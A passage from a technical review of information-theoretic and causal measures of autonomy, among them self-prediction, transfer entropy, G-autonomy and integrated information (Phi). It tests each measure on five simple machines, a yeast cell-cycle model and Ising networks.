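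Another problem is that the behaviour of finite machines is decidable. A deterministic machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so without input it must repeat a state within $2^n$ steps. An observer can therefore determine whether it will ever reach a given state by simulating it until the first repetition. Every physical computer has finite memory, and the five example machines have at most four states each. Azadi's construction avoids this problem only by using the environment as an unlimited tape, so the same agent's behaviour would be decidable in a finite environment.

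A defender can correctly reply that computing $2^n$ steps is infeasible once $n$ reaches a few hundred, and this may be the best way to save the idea. But it replaces undecidability with computational difficulty, which comes in degrees, and a good pseudo-random number generator is also very hard to predict. Azadi lists the effect of finite resources among the questions that need more work.

The formal definition of irreducibility has a technical flaw as well. It requires that, for almost all inputs $i$ to a process $P$,

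$$K(P(i)\,|\,i) \geq \text{running time of } P \text{ on } i - c,$$

where the left side is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, and $c$ is a constant. But $P$ is itself such a program, so the left side can never exceed the length of $P$ plus a constant, however long $P$ runs. Only processes with a fixed limit on their running time could satisfy the definition, and those are the opposite of what Azadi has in mind. The informal idea of a process without shortcuts survives, but it has to refer to the time that prediction takes and not to the length of a description.

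Finally, many undecidable processes are not agents. Rule 110, another elementary cellular automaton, can simulate any computer program, so some questions about its future are undecidable. But it is a row of cells that follows a fixed rule, and hardly anyone would say that it governs itself. This is consistent with the theorem, in which autonomy implies undecidability but not the reverse. However, it undermines Azadi's claim that undecidability provides a principled distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous systems, because undecidability would also have to imply autonomy. The step from irreducibility to agency has the same weakness. Azadi says that an agent can cope with an unpredictable world if evolution or learning has adapted its rules well, but then the adaptation explains the success.

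### Dynamical depth

In *Complexity and Dynamical Depth* (2014), Terrence Deacon and Spyridon Koutroufinis object to this approach from within systems theory. They argue that organisms differ from machines in how their processes build on one another, not in having more complex structure or output. A system's *dynamical depth* is the number of nested levels of such organisation, where each new level generates constraints that the level below lacks. Mechanical systems and gases that settle towards equilibrium have little depth. Self-organising systems, such as the convection cells in a heated liquid, have more because they create and sustain a pattern for as long as energy flows through them. Living systems have still more because their self-organising processes maintain the conditions for each other.

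By this standard, a bacterium ranks above a computer chip with billions of transistors and above the Mars rover that carries the chip. That order is right for constitutive autonomy, and none of the formulas for output complexity guarantees it. But Deacon and Koutroufinis give no formula for calculating the number of levels from a record of activity, so two analysts could disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. The five machines would all rank at the bottom of the scale, along with every other program that runs on ordinary hardware, however differently they behave.

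## Autonomy as independence from the environment

The autopoiesis ratio does not measure how much a system depends on its environment. Another family of measures accounts for this dependence by comparing how well an observer can predict the system's next state from the system itself with how well the observer can predict it from the environment.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) make the main proposal in *Autonomy*, the journal version of the Santa Fe working paper. They set two conditions: the environment must not determine what the system does next, and the system itself must. The copier fails the first condition because its input determines its every state. A cell that takes a fresh random value at every step meets the first condition but fails the second, because its present state has no influence on its next one.

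Entropy puts a number on each condition. Let $S_t$ be the system's state, and let $E_t^{(m)}$ stand for the last $m$ states of the environment, up to and including $E_t$. If the environment determines the system, $H(S_{t+1}|E_t^{(m)})$ is 0, so an autonomous system should have a high value. If the system determines itself, an observer who also knows $S_t$ should have little uncertainty left, so $H(S_{t+1}|S_t,E_t^{(m)})$ should be low. *Conditional self-prediction* is the difference:

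$$A_m = H(S_{t+1}|E_t^{(m)}) - H(S_{t+1}|S_t,E_t^{(m)}) = I(S_{t+1};S_t|E_t^{(m)}).$$

The copier gets 0 − 0 = 0 bits, and the random cell gets 1 − 1 = 0. A cell that flips at every step gets 1 − 0 = 1 bit, provided the observer doesn't know whether it started at 0 or 1.

### When to discount the environment

Discounting the environment is a mistake if the system controls it. Suppose a manager posts every decision on a noticeboard the day before acting on it. Someone who has read the board can predict the manager perfectly and learns nothing more by asking. Conditional self-prediction is then 0, although the board decided nothing. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore ignore the environment's history and use plain *self-prediction*:

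$$A^* = I(S_{t+1};S_t).$$

They use $A_m$ only for systems that cannot influence their environment. Most agents fall in between, and for these a record of behaviour may not be enough to tell whether the system or the environment caused a correlation.

Two simple machines show that this ambiguity can be complete. The first is the copier, driven by an environment that alternates between 0 and 1 instead of following coin tosses. The second is a single cell that flips at every step and drives its environment, which copies it. In both cases, the system and its environment always hold opposite values and swap them at every step. The two records are therefore identical, and $A^*$ is 1 bit and $A_1$ is 0 bits for both machines.

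Bertschinger and colleagues resolve this with a "causal" version of their measure, for cases in which the analyst knows how the system and environment interact. The analyst can then work out the effects of an intervention. Resetting the flipping cell would change its next state, but resetting the copier would not, because the copier takes its next state from the input.

Knowing the mechanism does not remove every difficulty. The 2006 working paper by Ay and colleagues recommended $A_m$ whenever the system cannot influence its environment. The 2008 version adds that the environment must not interact *synergetically* with the system, meaning that the two must not jointly determine something that neither determines alone. The parity machine is an extreme case, since neither its present state nor its input alone helps to predict its next state. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that the causal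 version does not help with such a machine, because the next state cannot be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

They tried their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life and a model of autopoiesis. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which patterns of live cells develop by a fixed rule. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that passes through four shapes and then reappears one cell further along a diagonal. If an observer follows the glider across an empty grid, tracks only its shape and doesn't know which shape it started from, both $A^*$ and $A_1$ are 2 bits. This calculation treats the moving pattern as the system. If the analyst instead chooses a fixed block of grid cells, the glider soon leaves the system.

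Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a grid simulation of autopoiesis in 1974. In the simulation, a catalyst produces the links of a membrane that surrounds it. The system's components come and go, so the analyst cannot define the system by listing them. Bertschinger and colleagues had taken the split between system and environment for granted, but they came to doubt that this assumption was as harmless as it seemed.

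### Information flow and closure

The third quantity in this family is the *information flow* from the environment to the system, which is how much the environment adds to a prediction that already uses the system's present state:

$$J = I(S_{t+1};E_t|S_t).$$

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call the same quantity by its more common name, *transfer entropy*. When $J$ is 0, the system is *informationally closed*.

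Krakauer and colleagues point out that a system can be informationally closed without being causally independent of its environment. Closure requires only that the system's state already predicts the environment's next effect on it. The copier with alternating input is closed even though the input sets its every state, because a 0 in the cell is always followed by a 1, and looking at the input adds nothing to that prediction.

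Krakauer and colleagues prove that closure implies a weaker property, *sufficiency*. A system is sufficient if its earlier states add nothing to a prediction from its present state. A sufficient system need not be closed. The copier with coin-toss input is sufficient because its past does not help predict its next state, but it is not closed because the environment contributes a full bit at every step.

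The chain rule connects all these quantities:

$$A^* + J = I(S_{t+1};E_t) + A_1.$$

Rearranging the equation gives a measure of *non-trivial closure*:

$$A^* - A_1 = I(S_{t+1};E_t) - J.$$

The clock is trivially closed because its environment doesn't affect it. Non-trivial closure is high when the environment carries information about the system's next state, but the system's current state already contains that information.

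The idea has attracted interest because a system that anticipates outside influences might be said to have a model of its environment, even if nobody can find an explicit representation inside it. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, trace this suggestion to Bertschinger and colleagues. They test it on an undisputed example of a model, the numbers that a statistical learner updates as it infers how often each outcome of a random process occurs. *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (2023) turns the idea into an engineering requirement that an informationally closed system share at least a minimum amount of information with its environment, so that it can rely on the information it already holds.

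A system can have high non-trivial closure even if its mechanism contains no model of anything. The copier has 1 bit when its input alternates, the most a one-bit system can have, but all the regularity is in the input. When the input is a series of coin tosses, its non-trivial closure drops to 0. An examiner could therefore switch the environment to a new pattern and see whether closure returns after a while. It should return for a learner that can pick up the pattern, whereas the copier's closure depends entirely on which pattern it receives.

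### The five machines

The table gives the values for the five machines with coin-toss input, in bits.

| Machine | $A^*$ | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $J$ | $A^*-A_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Delay line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The copier gets 0 on both versions of self-prediction, which is a clear improvement on the autopoiesis ratio. The other rows are less reassuring.

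The clock and the recording coin have the same values in every column, although the clock repeats a fixed cycle and the coin stores random tosses. $A_1$ is the difference between two entropies, which are 1 and 0 bits for the clock and 2 and 1 bits for the recording coin. The coin's entropies are higher because its next toss is unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about the present. Subtraction gives 1 bit in both cases, so an analyst should report both entropies as well as $A_1$.

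More memory raises the score of both kinds of machine without limit. If a new coin toss enters a row of 101 cells and every older toss shifts by one cell, both versions of self-prediction are 100 bits. The digital clock scores 16.4 bits, the same as its statistical complexity. Neither machine uses the information it carries forward.

The delay line shows that stored input counts as autonomy until the analyst looks far enough back. Its second cell holds the second-to-last input, so $A_1$ is 1 bit and $A_2$ is 0. A delay line with $k$ cells has $A_m = k - m$ bits until $m$ reaches $k$. The analyst must therefore know the length of the system's memory before choosing $m$. Long histories are hard to handle in practice, because even an environment with one bit per step has more than a million possible histories of 20 steps, and a record would have to contain each of them many times.

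Non-trivial closure is negative for the parity machine because the present state and the input determine the next state only jointly. Neither alone helps predict the next state, so $A^*$ is 0. Once an observer knows the input, however, the present state determines the next state, so $A_1$ is 1. The machine therefore has the lowest score in the table under $A^*$ and the highest under $A_1$.

The scores describe a machine in a particular environment, so the parity machine's values also change with the distribution of its inputs. If the input is 1 nine times in ten, $A^*$ rises to 0.53 bits and $J$ falls to 0.47, while $A_1$ stays at 1. If the input is always 1, the machine flips at every step and has the same values as the clock.

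A longer history also changes what $A_m$ measures. A deterministic system's starting state and its inputs since then determine its present state. An observer with a complete record of the environment is therefore uncertain only about the starting state, so $A_m$ cannot exceed that state's entropy. The single bit that the clock and the parity machine keep in the table is this uncertainty about the starting state. If the observer also knows the starting state, $A_m$ is 0 for every deterministic system, however sophisticated.

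### Three kinds of individuality

Krakauer and colleagues use these quantities to identify which parts of the world are individuals. Biologists usually identify individuals by features such as membranes or reproduction, but most worker ants do not reproduce, and a virus cannot complete its life cycle without a host cell's machinery. The 2020 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* proposes that an individual is whatever carries information about itself from its past into its future. On this view, individuality comes in degrees, can exist at several levels at once and does not require a physical boundary.

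They attach a different kind of individuality to each of the three measures. *Organismal* individuality is $A^*$, which they expect to be high for organisms that have absorbed a lot of information about their surroundings through adaptation or learning. *Colonial* individuality is $A_1$, and their examples are microbes and other aggregates that share little information with the environment and regulate themselves through constant interaction with it. The third kind, *environmentally determined* individuality, is $J$, as in a vortex that a temperature gradient creates in a fluid. (Neither $A^*$ nor $A_1$ can locate the edge of an individual without a further rule, since both can only grow or stay constant as the analyst adds variables to the system.)

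Krakauer and colleagues add detail with *partial information decomposition*, a method introduced by Paul Williams and Randall Beer. It addresses the problem that the chain rule left open, namely who gets the credit for information that system and environment both carry. The method splits the total information about the next state into four parts. *Shared* information is available from either the system or the environment. Information can also be *unique* to the system or unique to the environment, and *synergistic* information is available only to someone who knows both. The measures then become sums:

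$$A^* = \text{shared} + \text{unique to the system}$$

$$A_1 = \text{synergistic} + \text{unique to the system}$$

$$J = \text{synergistic} + \text{unique to the environment}$$

$$A^* - A_1 = \text{shared} - \text{synergistic}$$

The decomposition explains most of the table. The copier's bit is unique to the environment, the bits of the clock and the recording coin are unique to the system, and the parity machine's bit is synergistic. With alternating input, the copier's bit becomes shared, because the cell and the input predict the next state equally well.

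It also shows that synergy lowers $A^*-A_1$. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues mistakenly expected this difference to be high when an individual and its environment enter into complex synergistic relationships, and thought the measure best suited to communities. The 2020 version instead links colonies to $A_1$, which synergy raises. In that version, a large $A^*-A_1$ is a sign that inherited information about the environment outweighs information gained through ongoing interaction.

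A weakness of the method is that researchers disagree about how to calculate the four parts. In the delay line, for example, the next state consists of two independent bits, one copied from the input and one from the line's own first cell, so it seems obvious that each source contributes 1 unique bit. A later definition by Bertschinger and others gives this answer, but Williams and Beer's original formula gives 1 shared bit and 1 synergistic bit, because it compares only how much information the sources provide, not whether it is the same information. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use the decomposition only to support their intuitions. The dispute does not affect $A^*$, $A_1$ or $J$.

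They illustrate their scheme with a system and an environment that can each be +1 or −1. The probability that the system's next state is $s'$, given its present state $s$ and the environment's state $e$, is

$$P(s'|s,e) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-2s'(\delta+\alpha s+\beta e+\gamma se)]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the system's influence on itself, $\beta$ that of the environment's influence, $\gamma$ that of their joint influence, and $\delta$ a constant bias. If $\beta$ is very large and the other terms are 0, the system is a copier. If only $\gamma$ is large, it is a parity machine, where +1 represents 0 and −1 represents 1.

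When the environment is random and $\gamma$ is 0, Krakauer and colleagues find that organismal and colonial individuality are hard to tell apart. As $\gamma$ increases, the two diverge, and organismal individuality persists only where $\alpha$ is high. In another set of runs, where the environment keeps its state in about 98% of steps, systems with a strong environmental influence have high $A^*$ and low $A_1$ and $J$. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, with the flow of information from the environment "internalized into the system".

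The word "adaptation" overstates what happens here. In the limit of very large $\beta$, the system is a pure copier, and in this slowly changing environment it has an $A^*$ of 0.87 bits, an $A_1$ of 0 and a $J$ of 0.13. In the random environment, the same copier has an $A^*$ and $A_1$ of 0 and a $J$ of 1. Its internal mechanism is the same in both cases, so all its organismal individuality comes from the predictability of its environment. Krakauer and colleagues concede that information theory gains its generality by giving up mechanism, and they compare their approach to Darwin's theory, which also does not depend on any one mechanism of selection. Ignoring mechanism may be acceptable in a survey of candidate individuals, where false positives can be checked later, but it is a serious problem if $A^*$ is the only evidence that a system governs itself.

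Researchers have begun to use the approach in ecology. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies it to models of ecosystems, treating the populations of a chosen set of species as the system and the total population of the remaining species as the environment. A set counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding another species makes the prediction worse.

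### G-autonomy

Entropies are hard to estimate from short or continuous records. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, therefore measures autonomy with linear regression. He builds on a test by the economist Clive Granger, in which one series "Granger-causes" a second if its past improves a prediction that already uses the second's own past. Seth instead calls a variable *G-autonomous* if its own past improves a prediction of its future that already uses the past of external variables.

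The calculation compares two regressions for a variable $X$ with an external variable $Z$. One uses only the past of $Z$, and the other also uses the past of $X$:

$$X_t = \sum_{k=1}^{r} c_k Z_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$X_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k X_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{r} c'_k Z_{t-k} + \varepsilon'_t$$

The terms $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon'_t$ are the prediction errors. G-autonomy is the logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

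$$\text{G-autonomy} = \ln\frac{\text{var}(\varepsilon_t)}{\text{var}(\varepsilon'_t)}.$$

It is 0 if the past of $X$ adds nothing, and about 0.69 if it halves the error variance.

For variables that follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the multivariate bell curve), G-autonomy is twice the conditional self-prediction computed from the system's last $p$ states instead of its present state alone. This is because the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, so a log ratio of error variances is proportional to a difference between two conditional entropies. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved the corresponding result for influence from outside, that Granger causality from the environment to the system is exactly twice the transfer entropy. Both results use natural units instead of bits.

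The equivalence lets a researcher use regression where estimating entropies would be impractical. Barnett and colleagues note that simple estimates of transfer entropy from binned data often fail to converge on the right value. They also know of no general significance test for transfer entropy, whereas Granger causality has one. They warn that researchers can identify physical causes unambiguously only by perturbing the system. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) adds that correlation can suppress both measures, so a low value of either is weak evidence that the environment has little influence.

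G-autonomy inherits the problem of remembered noise as well. Take a system that follows

$$X_t = 0.8X_{t-1} + 0.6Z_{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

where $Z$ and the noise are independent, take fresh values at each step and have a variance of 1. With only the latest value of $Z$ in the regressions, G-autonomy is 1.23. With the complete history of $Z$, it falls to 1.02, which is $-\ln(1-0.8^2)$. The environment's coefficient of 0.6 does not appear in that expression, and neither does the size of the noise. What remains is how long the system retains its own random fluctuations, and fluctuations a thousand times smaller would give the same score.

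Linear regression can also miss self-determination altogether, which is a limitation of the linear model rather than of the idea behind G-autonomy. The parity machine's next state has no linear relationship with its present state or its input, so its G-autonomy is 0, although its $A_1$ is 1 bit.

Seth tested his measure on an agent-based model of predation, which simulates individual predators and prey, and found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy. This is evidence that the measure responds to something in simulated agents, and it fits the view that adapted agents have more control over their behaviour. However, it supports the measure only if we already accept that adaptation makes agents more autonomous. Adaptation can also make movements smoother or more persistent, and either change would make an agent's future easier to predict from its past. A stronger test would include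 agents adapted to a task that requires only quick reflexes. Their G-autonomy should not rise merely because they perform well.

The choice of variables raises another problem, which *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) illustrates with a duplicated component. If someone adds an identical copy of a G-autonomous component and counts the copy as an external variable, the original's own past no longer adds anything to the prediction, so its G-autonomy disappears. A robot's controller, for example, would lose its measured autonomy if engineers added an identical backup and treated it as external. The paper solves this by extending G-autonomy to groups of variables, so that the two components can be autonomous together even though neither is autonomous alone.

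Related measures apply the idea to levels of description within one system. For instance, an observer may be able to predict a flock's path without tracking each bird. Seth calls a large-scale process *G-emergent* if it both depends on its small-scale components and is G-autonomous from them. Barnett and Seth (2021) later defined *dynamical independence*, which a large-scale process has if it behaves like a system "in its own right", with its own laws. A flock that meets this standard is independent of the details of its birds but may still depend on its environment, such as the wind.

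### Memory, noise and joint control

Most of what agents use to guide themselves came from outside at some point, which supports Albantakis's view that memory should count toward autonomy to some degree. One can object that the delay line's stored input is still input, but anyone who accepts this objection must keep increasing $m$ until it covers the environment's whole past. The same reasoning would deny autonomy to a person whose language, skills and values came from their upbringing.

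The disagreement is easier to handle if the analyst reports $A_m$ for a range of history lengths instead of picking one. $A_1$ describes independence from the present input, and larger values of $m$ describe independence from more of the past. For the delay line, $A_m$ drops to 0 at two steps, while for the parity machine it stays at 1 bit. These values show how long a system can keep using what it received, but not whether it uses its memory for anything. A tape recorder, for example, would keep a high $A_m$ over long histories.

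Remembered noise also has a partial defence. A random mutation that a lineage passes on for thousands of generations is remembered noise, and biologists readily treat it as part of what makes the lineage distinct. In Krakauer and colleagues' view, it should count towards individuality. But a mutation can alter how an organism lives, whereas the recording coin's tosses alter only a cell that stores them for one more step. Self-prediction does not capture this difference because it has no term for the system's effects on anything else, so the defence works much better for individuality than for behavioural autonomy.

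Some researchers regard joint control as the normal condition of an autonomous system. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands, 2025), a preprint that tests its ideas in the Game of Life, argues that neither an autonomous system nor its environment can fully specify the system's next state. It emphasises *selectivity*, the way a system's structure determines how it responds, so that the same surroundings can produce different responses in different states. The parity machine is selective in this sense, since an input of 1 sends it from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The copier responds identically in both states. $A_1$ registers this difference, which is a good reason to prefer it to $A^*$ for machines like these.

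Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands say that a system is self-determining when it influences its next state more than the environment does. In the parity machine the two influences are equal. Each gives 0 bits of information about the next state alone and 1 bit once the other is known, so by these measures the machine would narrowly fail their test. They also hold that self-determination is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

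## Autonomy as integrated causal structure

Self-prediction treats the whole system as a single variable. If an analyst counts two clocks in separate rooms as one system, the system's self-prediction is 2 bits, although neither clock affects the other. Albantakis notes that measures of informational closure and dynamical complexity have the same weakness, because they can give similar results for several independent modules and for one unified system.

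Some researchers therefore hold that a system is autonomous only if it is a single whole whose parts constrain one another irreducibly, meaning that any division into separate parts would lose some of those constraints. If a division loses none, the supposed whole is only a grouping chosen by the analyst. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes autonomous systems as integrated wholes that define and maintain their own borders.

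The measures of integrated causal structure come from integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed to explain consciousness. Farnsworth argues that its main quantity can describe the "wholeness" of a causal network whether or not the theory is right about consciousness.

### Effective information

*Effective information* is the interventional counterpart of self-prediction. An investigator sets the system into each of its $n$ possible states equally often and measures how much each setting changes the probabilities of the next state:

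$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{KL}\big(P(S_{t+1}|do(s))\,\|\,P(S_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $do(s)$ means that the investigator sets the system to state $s$, and $P(S_{t+1})$ is the average over all settings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures, in bits, how much two probability distributions differ.

The clock's self-prediction is 1 bit, but its effective information is 2 bits, because each of the four possible settings leads to a different next state. The delay line and the recording coin each have 1 bit of effective information, because only one of their two cells passes its value on. The copier has 0 bits. The parity machine has 0 bits if its input remains a coin toss, but 1 bit if the investigator holds the input constant.

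If the investigator instead weights the states by how often they normally occur, as Bertschinger and colleagues do in their causal version of self-prediction, the clock again scores 1 bit.

### The whole minus its parts

Effective information still treats the system as one variable. A simple way to bring in the parts is to subtract what each part predicts about itself:

$$W = I(S_{t+1};S_t) - \sum_i I(S^i_{t+1};S^i_t),$$

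where $S^i$ is the $i$-th cell. If $W$ is positive, the whole predicts more about its next state than the cells do separately.

The clock's score is −1 bit when calculated from observed activity. The state of the whole clock gives 1 bit of information about its next state. Each cell alternates between 0 and 1, so its value also gives 1 bit about its own next value. The two cells always hold opposite values, so they carry the same bit, and the calculation subtracts it twice: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

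Under uniform interventions, the clock scores +2 bits. Each cell takes its next value from the other, and the investigator sets the two independently, so neither cell's present value helps predict its own next value. The pair still determines the next state completely, so the score is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits.

The interventional score is the better guide here. Two separate cells that start with opposite values and flip at every step produce the same record as the clock, so they also score −1 on observed activity, although they are two machines. Under uniform interventions, each cell's value predicts its own next value and the pair adds no further information, so the score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

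The delay line scores +1 with either method, because its four states already occur equally often. Neither cell predicts its own next value, but the first cell's value moves into the second, so the pair predicts 1 bit of its next state. However, the first cell would behave the same way without the second. A positive $W$ therefore shows only that information passes between the parts, not that each depends on the other.

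### Cutting the system

To calculate the measure Φ (capital phi), the analyst accounts for one-way influence by cutting connections in one direction at a time. For each division of the system into two parts, the analyst replaces the signals from one part to the other with random noise and calculates how much this changes the system's causal constraints. The cut that changes them least is the *minimum information partition*, and the size of that change is Φ.

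The full calculation has two levels. The first concerns *mechanisms*, which are sets of one or more elements in their current state. The analyst calculates how a mechanism's state constrains the past and next states of other elements, and then looks for the least damaging cut. For a mechanism in state $y$ and its effects on a set of elements $Z$, Marshall and colleagues use

$$\varphi_{\text{effect}} = \max_Z \min_{\text{cut}} D\big(p(z_{t+1}|y_t),\,p^{\text{cut}}(z_{t+1}|y_t)\big).$$

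$D$ is the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The formula for causes uses $z_{t-1}$ instead, and the mechanism's score φ (small phi) is the smaller of the two results. All the mechanisms with φ above 0 make up the system's cause–effect structure $C$. The second level cuts the system as a whole:

$$\Phi = \min_{\text{cut}} D(C, C^{\text{cut}}).$$

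In the clock, every cut removes one cell's only source of input, so Φ is above 0. In the delay line, no connections run from the second cell to the first, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is 0. For the same reason, Φ is 0 for every purely feed-forward network, in which signals pass from the first layer to the last and never return, regardless of what the network can do. A single pass through the layers of a language model is one example. Albantakis also assigns a Φ of 0 to networks whose only loops run from a unit back to itself, such as the parity machine.

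| Machine | Effective information (bits) | $W$, observed (bits) | $W$, uniform interventions (bits) | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | no parts | no parts | 0 |
| Clock | 2 | −1 | +2 | above 0 |
| Recording coin | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Parity machine (random input) | 0 | no parts | no parts | 0 |
| Delay line | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The clock is therefore the only integrated machine of the five, although it responds to nothing. It has the same Φ when it has stopped at 00, because Φ depends on what each cell would do if the other had a different value. These results make sense if integration is one requirement for autonomy, but not if Φ is supposed to measure how much autonomy a system has.

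To find where a system ends, the analyst calculates Φ for every set of elements in a network, holding everything outside the set at its current state. A set is a local maximum if it has a higher Φ than the neighboring sets formed by adding or removing elements. The theory treats the edge of such a set as a causal border. Unlike self-prediction, Φ can fall when the analyst adds variables. For example, adding the copier to the clock reduces Φ to 0 because the two machines are not connected.

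### A model of the yeast cell cycle

Marshall and colleagues looked for such borders in a Boolean model of the fission yeast cell cycle, in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. Each of the model's nine nodes stands for a regulatory protein that is either present (1) or absent (0). At every step, each node adds up its activating and inhibiting inputs. It switches on if the total is above a threshold, switches off if it is below, and otherwise keeps its state. From the right starting state, the network passes through nine states that match the phases of the real cycle. Of its 512 possible states, 378 lead to the same final state.

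The node SK sends signals but receives none, so it cannot belong to an integrated set. In the final state of the cycle, the other eight nodes together had a Φ of 0.431, the highest of any set. Two smaller sets were also local maxima, one of six nodes with a Φ of 0.001 and one of three (Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1) with a Φ of 0.090.

A separate test supports the importance of the three-node set. Marshall and colleagues held each node in turn at its final value and counted how many starting states then led to the normal end of the cycle. The number increased only when they held one of these three nodes. Together, the three nodes also push four "control" nodes towards their final values. Earlier researchers had found that fixing those four from outside can steer the whole network to its normal end. Marshall and colleagues interpret the influence of the three nodes as the network regulating itself.

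The eight nodes inside the border are exactly those that the wiring diagram joins in loops, and no arrow leads to SK, so anyone could draw the border without calculating Φ. Calculating Φ also shows that borders depend on the network's state. The eight-node set was a local maximum in all eight states of the cycle for which Φ is defined. But when only SK is active, which doesn't happen in the normal cycle, the only local maximum is a set of six nodes.

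Marshall and colleagues also tested a reduced network, the "backbone", with only the connections it needs to pass through the same nine states. Its Φ was 0. Its largest connected core had six nodes and was a local maximum in only three of the eight states. They conclude that a system can perform a function without being integrated, and suggest that some chemical systems before the origin of life may have worked without being autonomous. Critics draw the opposite conclusion from such pairs of networks, an objection they call the unfolding argument.

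However, the connections missing from the backbone make the full yeast network more robust, so it completes its cycle from more starting states. In this example, integration comes with a difference in behaviour that an experimenter could detect by disturbing the network.

Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs validation. It covers only a small part of a cell and has no membrane. A model of a whole cell might place the membrane inside the causal border, as biologists usually assume, or it might show that the membrane only provides favourable background conditions. A stronger test would include the cell's surroundings, or several cells, and check whether the borders fall in the right places. They also predict that, in laboratory experiments, removing the genes for the three key proteins together would have a larger effect on a real cell than the separate removals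 combined.

### Very large systems

A whole-cell model is far too large for the standard calculation. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, avoided this obstacle by studying infinitely large systems, which are sometimes easier to solve. They used the kinetic Ising model, a standard model of collective behaviour in physics. Each unit is +1 or −1 and tends to align with the average of all the others, with a strength $J$. The average $m$ settles at a solution of

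$$m = \tanh(Jm).$$

The critical point is at $J = 1$. Below it, the units balance out and $m$ is 0, while above it most of them align in one direction.

In such a uniform network, the least damaging cut isolates a single unit. With $N$ units, this has the same effect as multiplying $J$ by $1 - 1/N$. As $N$ grows, φ therefore becomes a measure of how sensitive the average is to the coupling strength:

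$$\varphi = \frac{J}{2}\left|\frac{dm}{dJ}\right| \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{4\sqrt{J-1}} \quad \text{just above } J=1.$$

This is about 4.3 at $J = 1.01$ and 43 at $J = 1.0001$, and it grows without limit as $J$ approaches 1. Away from the critical point it stays finite even in an infinite system, so integration per unit tends to 0, as *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* points out. Aguilera and Di Paolo infer that a system must stay near a critical point to remain integrated as it grows. *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and 'Consciousness' at Criticality* reports a similar transition in simulations of 159 networks of five nodes each, so the effect does not require infinite size.

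Aguilera and Di Paolo then used the measure to decide whether an agent is a unit in its own right or only part of a larger one. Their agent is a region whose units influence each other with strength $J_r$. It is coupled in both directions, with strength $J_c$, to an environment without internal connections. The critical point lies where $J_r + J_c^2 = 2$. Near it, φ grows without limit for both the agent and the combined system, but their ratio is fixed:

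$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{agent}}}{\varphi_{\text{agent + environment}}} = \frac{J_r}{J_c^2}.$$

The agent is therefore more integrated than the combined system when $J_c$ is below 1, and less integrated when $J_c$ is above 1. The ratio of the agent's integration to the combined system's is 1.36 to 0.64 at $J_c = 0.8$ and 0.56 to 1.44 at $J_c = 1.2$.

In a third model, they gave the agent two internal regions and tuned the connections to maximise its integration in five environments. The two regions ended up inhibiting each other, and φ could grow without limit for any $J_c$ between about −1.21 and 1.21. This shows that internal regulation can preserve integration when the environment changes. But the search rewarded integration directly, so the result does not show whether an agent pursuing another goal would develop such regulation.

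The work also led Aguilera and Di Paolo to question three assumptions of the theory. The standard measure covers a single time step, but near a critical point the effects of a cut build up over many steps. The theory also treats elements outside a mechanism as random noise, which produced false peaks away from the true critical point in their model, so they let those elements behave normally instead. Finally, they doubt that the value of φ in a finite system is the most informative result, and prefer to compare how integration grows in different parts of a system. Their own measure covers effects but not causes and omits the second level of the calculation, so it is related to Φ but not identical to it.

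### What caused an action

A causal border does not show whether the system's actions originate inside it. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) suggest that an agent must be an open system with stable borders that it defines and maintains itself, and that it must also be able to perform actions that originate within it.

For the second condition they use a measure of *actual causation*, the question of which earlier event brought about a particular later one. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, define the strength of the link between a candidate cause $x$ and an event $y$ as

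$$\alpha(x,y) = \log_2\frac{\pi(x|y)}{\pi(x|y)_{\text{MIP}}}.$$

Here $\pi(x|y)$ is the probability that $x$ occurred, given $y$, if all earlier states were equally likely. The denominator is the same probability after the least damaging cut. The candidate with the highest α is the actual cause. If a larger and a smaller set tie, the smaller one is the cause.

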